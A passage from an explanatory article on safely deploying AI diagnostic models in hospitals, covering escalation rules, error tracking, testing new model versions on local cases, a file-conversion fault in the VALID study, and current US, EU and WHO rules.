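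Bassett and colleagues call for ways to escalate uncertain or high-risk cases. An escalation rule needs to specify who reviews the patient and how soon. For example, if the model lists a disease that could kill within hours and the doctor has not ruled it out, the registrar might have to review the patient within 30 minutes. A disagreement about a less urgent disease could wait for the next ward round. Without such a rule, the most junior doctor on duty has to choose between the model and their own judgement.

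The hospital should then count serious errors, including those that occur when doctors follow the model and those that occur when they reject its correct advice, because an average score would hide both. It should also record how often doctors open the program at different hours, since a drop in use like the one at Rambam can make a tool useless without any visible failure.

Model companies replace their models every few months, and a new version can be better on average but worse for some patients. A hospital can keep a few hundred of its own past cases private and test each new version on them before switching. At VALID's prices of roughly 1 to 50 cents per case, 300 cases would cost $3 to $150 in model fees, and checking the answers would cost more.

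These tests should cover the whole system, including the software that feeds files to the model. In VALID, a conversion error made every radiology report illegible, but the models still gave confident diagnoses. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed the tie-breaker cases. On a ward, the same fault could have affected patients for months. A few test files with a decisive fact in the radiology report would reveal it within minutes.

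### Current rules

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support software follows a 2016 law that exempts some programs from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals check the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely on the program. A model that reads CT scans, as VALID's did, would not qualify, but a similar tool limited to notes and laboratory results might.

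The European Union regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The World Health Organization's nonbinding 2024 guidance on large multimodal models advises governments to require independent audits once such models are widely used.

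Regulatory clearance does not show that a model will improve a hospital's diagnoses, as the trial of Prof. Valmed illustrates.
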